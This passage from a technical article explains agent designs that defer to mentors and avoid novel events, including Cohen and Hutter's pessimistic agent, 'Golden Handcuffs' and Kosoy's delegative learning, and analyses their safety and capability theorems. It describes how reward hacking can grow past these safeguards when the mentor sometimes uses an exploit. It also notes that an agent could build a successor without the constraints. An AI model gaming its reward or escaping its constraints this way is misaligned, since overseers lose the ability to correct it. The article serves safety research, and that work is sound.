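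where w is the prior probability of the true environment. The number c compares this with the prior probability of a modified environment, which is identical to the true one until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards.

The proof reverses the earlier argument that the agent must try everything because an untried action might lead to heaven. Now the agent cannot rule out that an event E, which has not yet happened, leads to hell. Until E occurs, the modified environment predicts the data as well as the true one does, so it keeps its share of the posterior. If β is high enough for the agent to take the modified environment into account, causing E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent prefers anything else or hands over. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even think of it in advance.

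The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first helps because it raises the probability of the true environment before the agent begins to choose.

The mentor can be any policy among the agent's hypotheses about mentors, but the theorem rules out a catastrophe only if the mentor would never cause it. The agent can do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. The main weakness is that nobody can run the agent with a large set of hypotheses. Its performance guarantee also holds only in the limit and gives no rate of convergence.

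### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar caution from an agent that maximises ordinary expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes environments that can give a reward of −L, where L is large. After long experience of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new and, as far as it knows, could lose a great deal.

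Suppose the 1% hypothesis in the unfamiliar-action example predicts −L forever instead of 0. The action's expected value is then 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.01 × L. With L = 0 this is 0.79, and the agent takes the action. Once L is above about 9, the familiar action is better. Changing the prediction to −L would not change how often Thompson sampling takes the unfamiliar action, because proportional choice does not depend on the size of a loss.

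Avoiding novelty isn't enough when something new has already happened and every option looks bad, so the agent hands over to a mentor for one round whenever the highest expected value it can find is −1 or less. With L = 999, it does so if it sees at least a 0.2% chance that the reward will be −999 forever whatever it does, even if every other outcome would give the maximum reward. To learn from its mentors, of which there can be several, the agent also lets a randomly chosen one take over for a stretch of rounds. A stretch begins in round t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) rounds, where γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before.

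The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor, excluding any mentor the agent almost never selects. In all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T rounds, the agent's value is close to or above that mentor's. The share of rounds in which mentors act falls slowly to zero. With γ = 0.99, the random stretches alone would take up about 70% of rounds around round one million, 26% around round one billion and 4% around round one trillion.

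The safety theorem measures how simple an event is by the length K of the shortest program that recognises it, in bits. The agent's prior covers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for some constant C, the agent never causes the event until a mentor has done so. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's result, this holds with certainty and does not depend on how probable the true environment was at the start. The reason is again an environment that matches the real one until the event and then turns into a hell. The simpler the event, the more prior probability this environment has, and the smaller the L needed to make the agent avoid it.

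Each additional bit doubles the required L, and a large L weakens the capability theorem. The theorem bounds the sum of squared shortfalls, which can never exceed T, but one term of the bound is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). Even with L = 999, this term alone exceeds T until about 2 × 10²⁰ rounds, so the bound gives no information before then. The agent could learn sooner, but the proof does not guarantee it.

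Ebtekar and Cohen assume that no mentor would ever cause the event in question, even after taking over in a situation that the agent or another mentor created. A mentor must know a safe action but need not recognise every dangerous one. The agent avoids harmless novelties as firmly as harmful ones, so it may never achieve results that its mentors could not. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

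### If the reward model is wrong

These designs protect against traps, but their performance guarantees all concern the reward the agent observes. In the earlier example, the exploit does better than the honest arm by the proxy (80% against 70%) but worse by the true measure (30% against 70%).

Kosoy's agent is given its reward function at the start and never revises it. Neither arm is a trap, so a sane advisor must sometimes choose the arm with the higher proxy reward, which is the exploit. An advisor who always refuses the exploit does not meet the definition of sane, and none of the agent's hypotheses describes such an advisor, so the guarantees no longer apply. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a variant in which only the advisor knows the reward function. But according to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, that variant needs a much better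 advisor, whose most likely choice is always the optimal action.

The two pessimistic designs do better if the mentor never pulls the exploit arm. The first pull would then be an unprecedented event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent never makes it. The agent stays with the honest arm even if nobody knows that the other arm is an exploit.

This protection weakens if the mentor sometimes pulls the exploit arm. The Golden Handcuffs safety theorem allows the agent to cause the nth occurrence of an event only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds L / 2^(K + C). If that ratio is 1,000, the agent's own first pull can come no earlier than the 37th overall. After enough pulls by the mentor, the agent can learn that the arm gives a proxy reward of 0.8 and switch to it. It then outperforms the mentor on the proxy, as the capability theorem permits, while its true reward falls. The mentor has a chance to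 step in when reward hacking begins with something new, but not when it grows out of normal behaviour, as it would at a news site whose editors already run some misleading headlines.

All three designs also assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This is a mild assumption for an agent that considers every computable environment, but no computer can run such an agent exactly. A practical version would consider a smaller set, and its caution would depend on which disasters that set includes. The hypotheses that make the agent cautious are usually false, since most new events do not lead to hell, but they only have to be in the set and not yet refuted. If a neural network assigns zero probability to an unfamiliar action ending badly, a larger L or a higher β will not make it cautious about that action. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks resemble their idealised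 prior closely enough for existing training methods to work, but they have not yet tested this.
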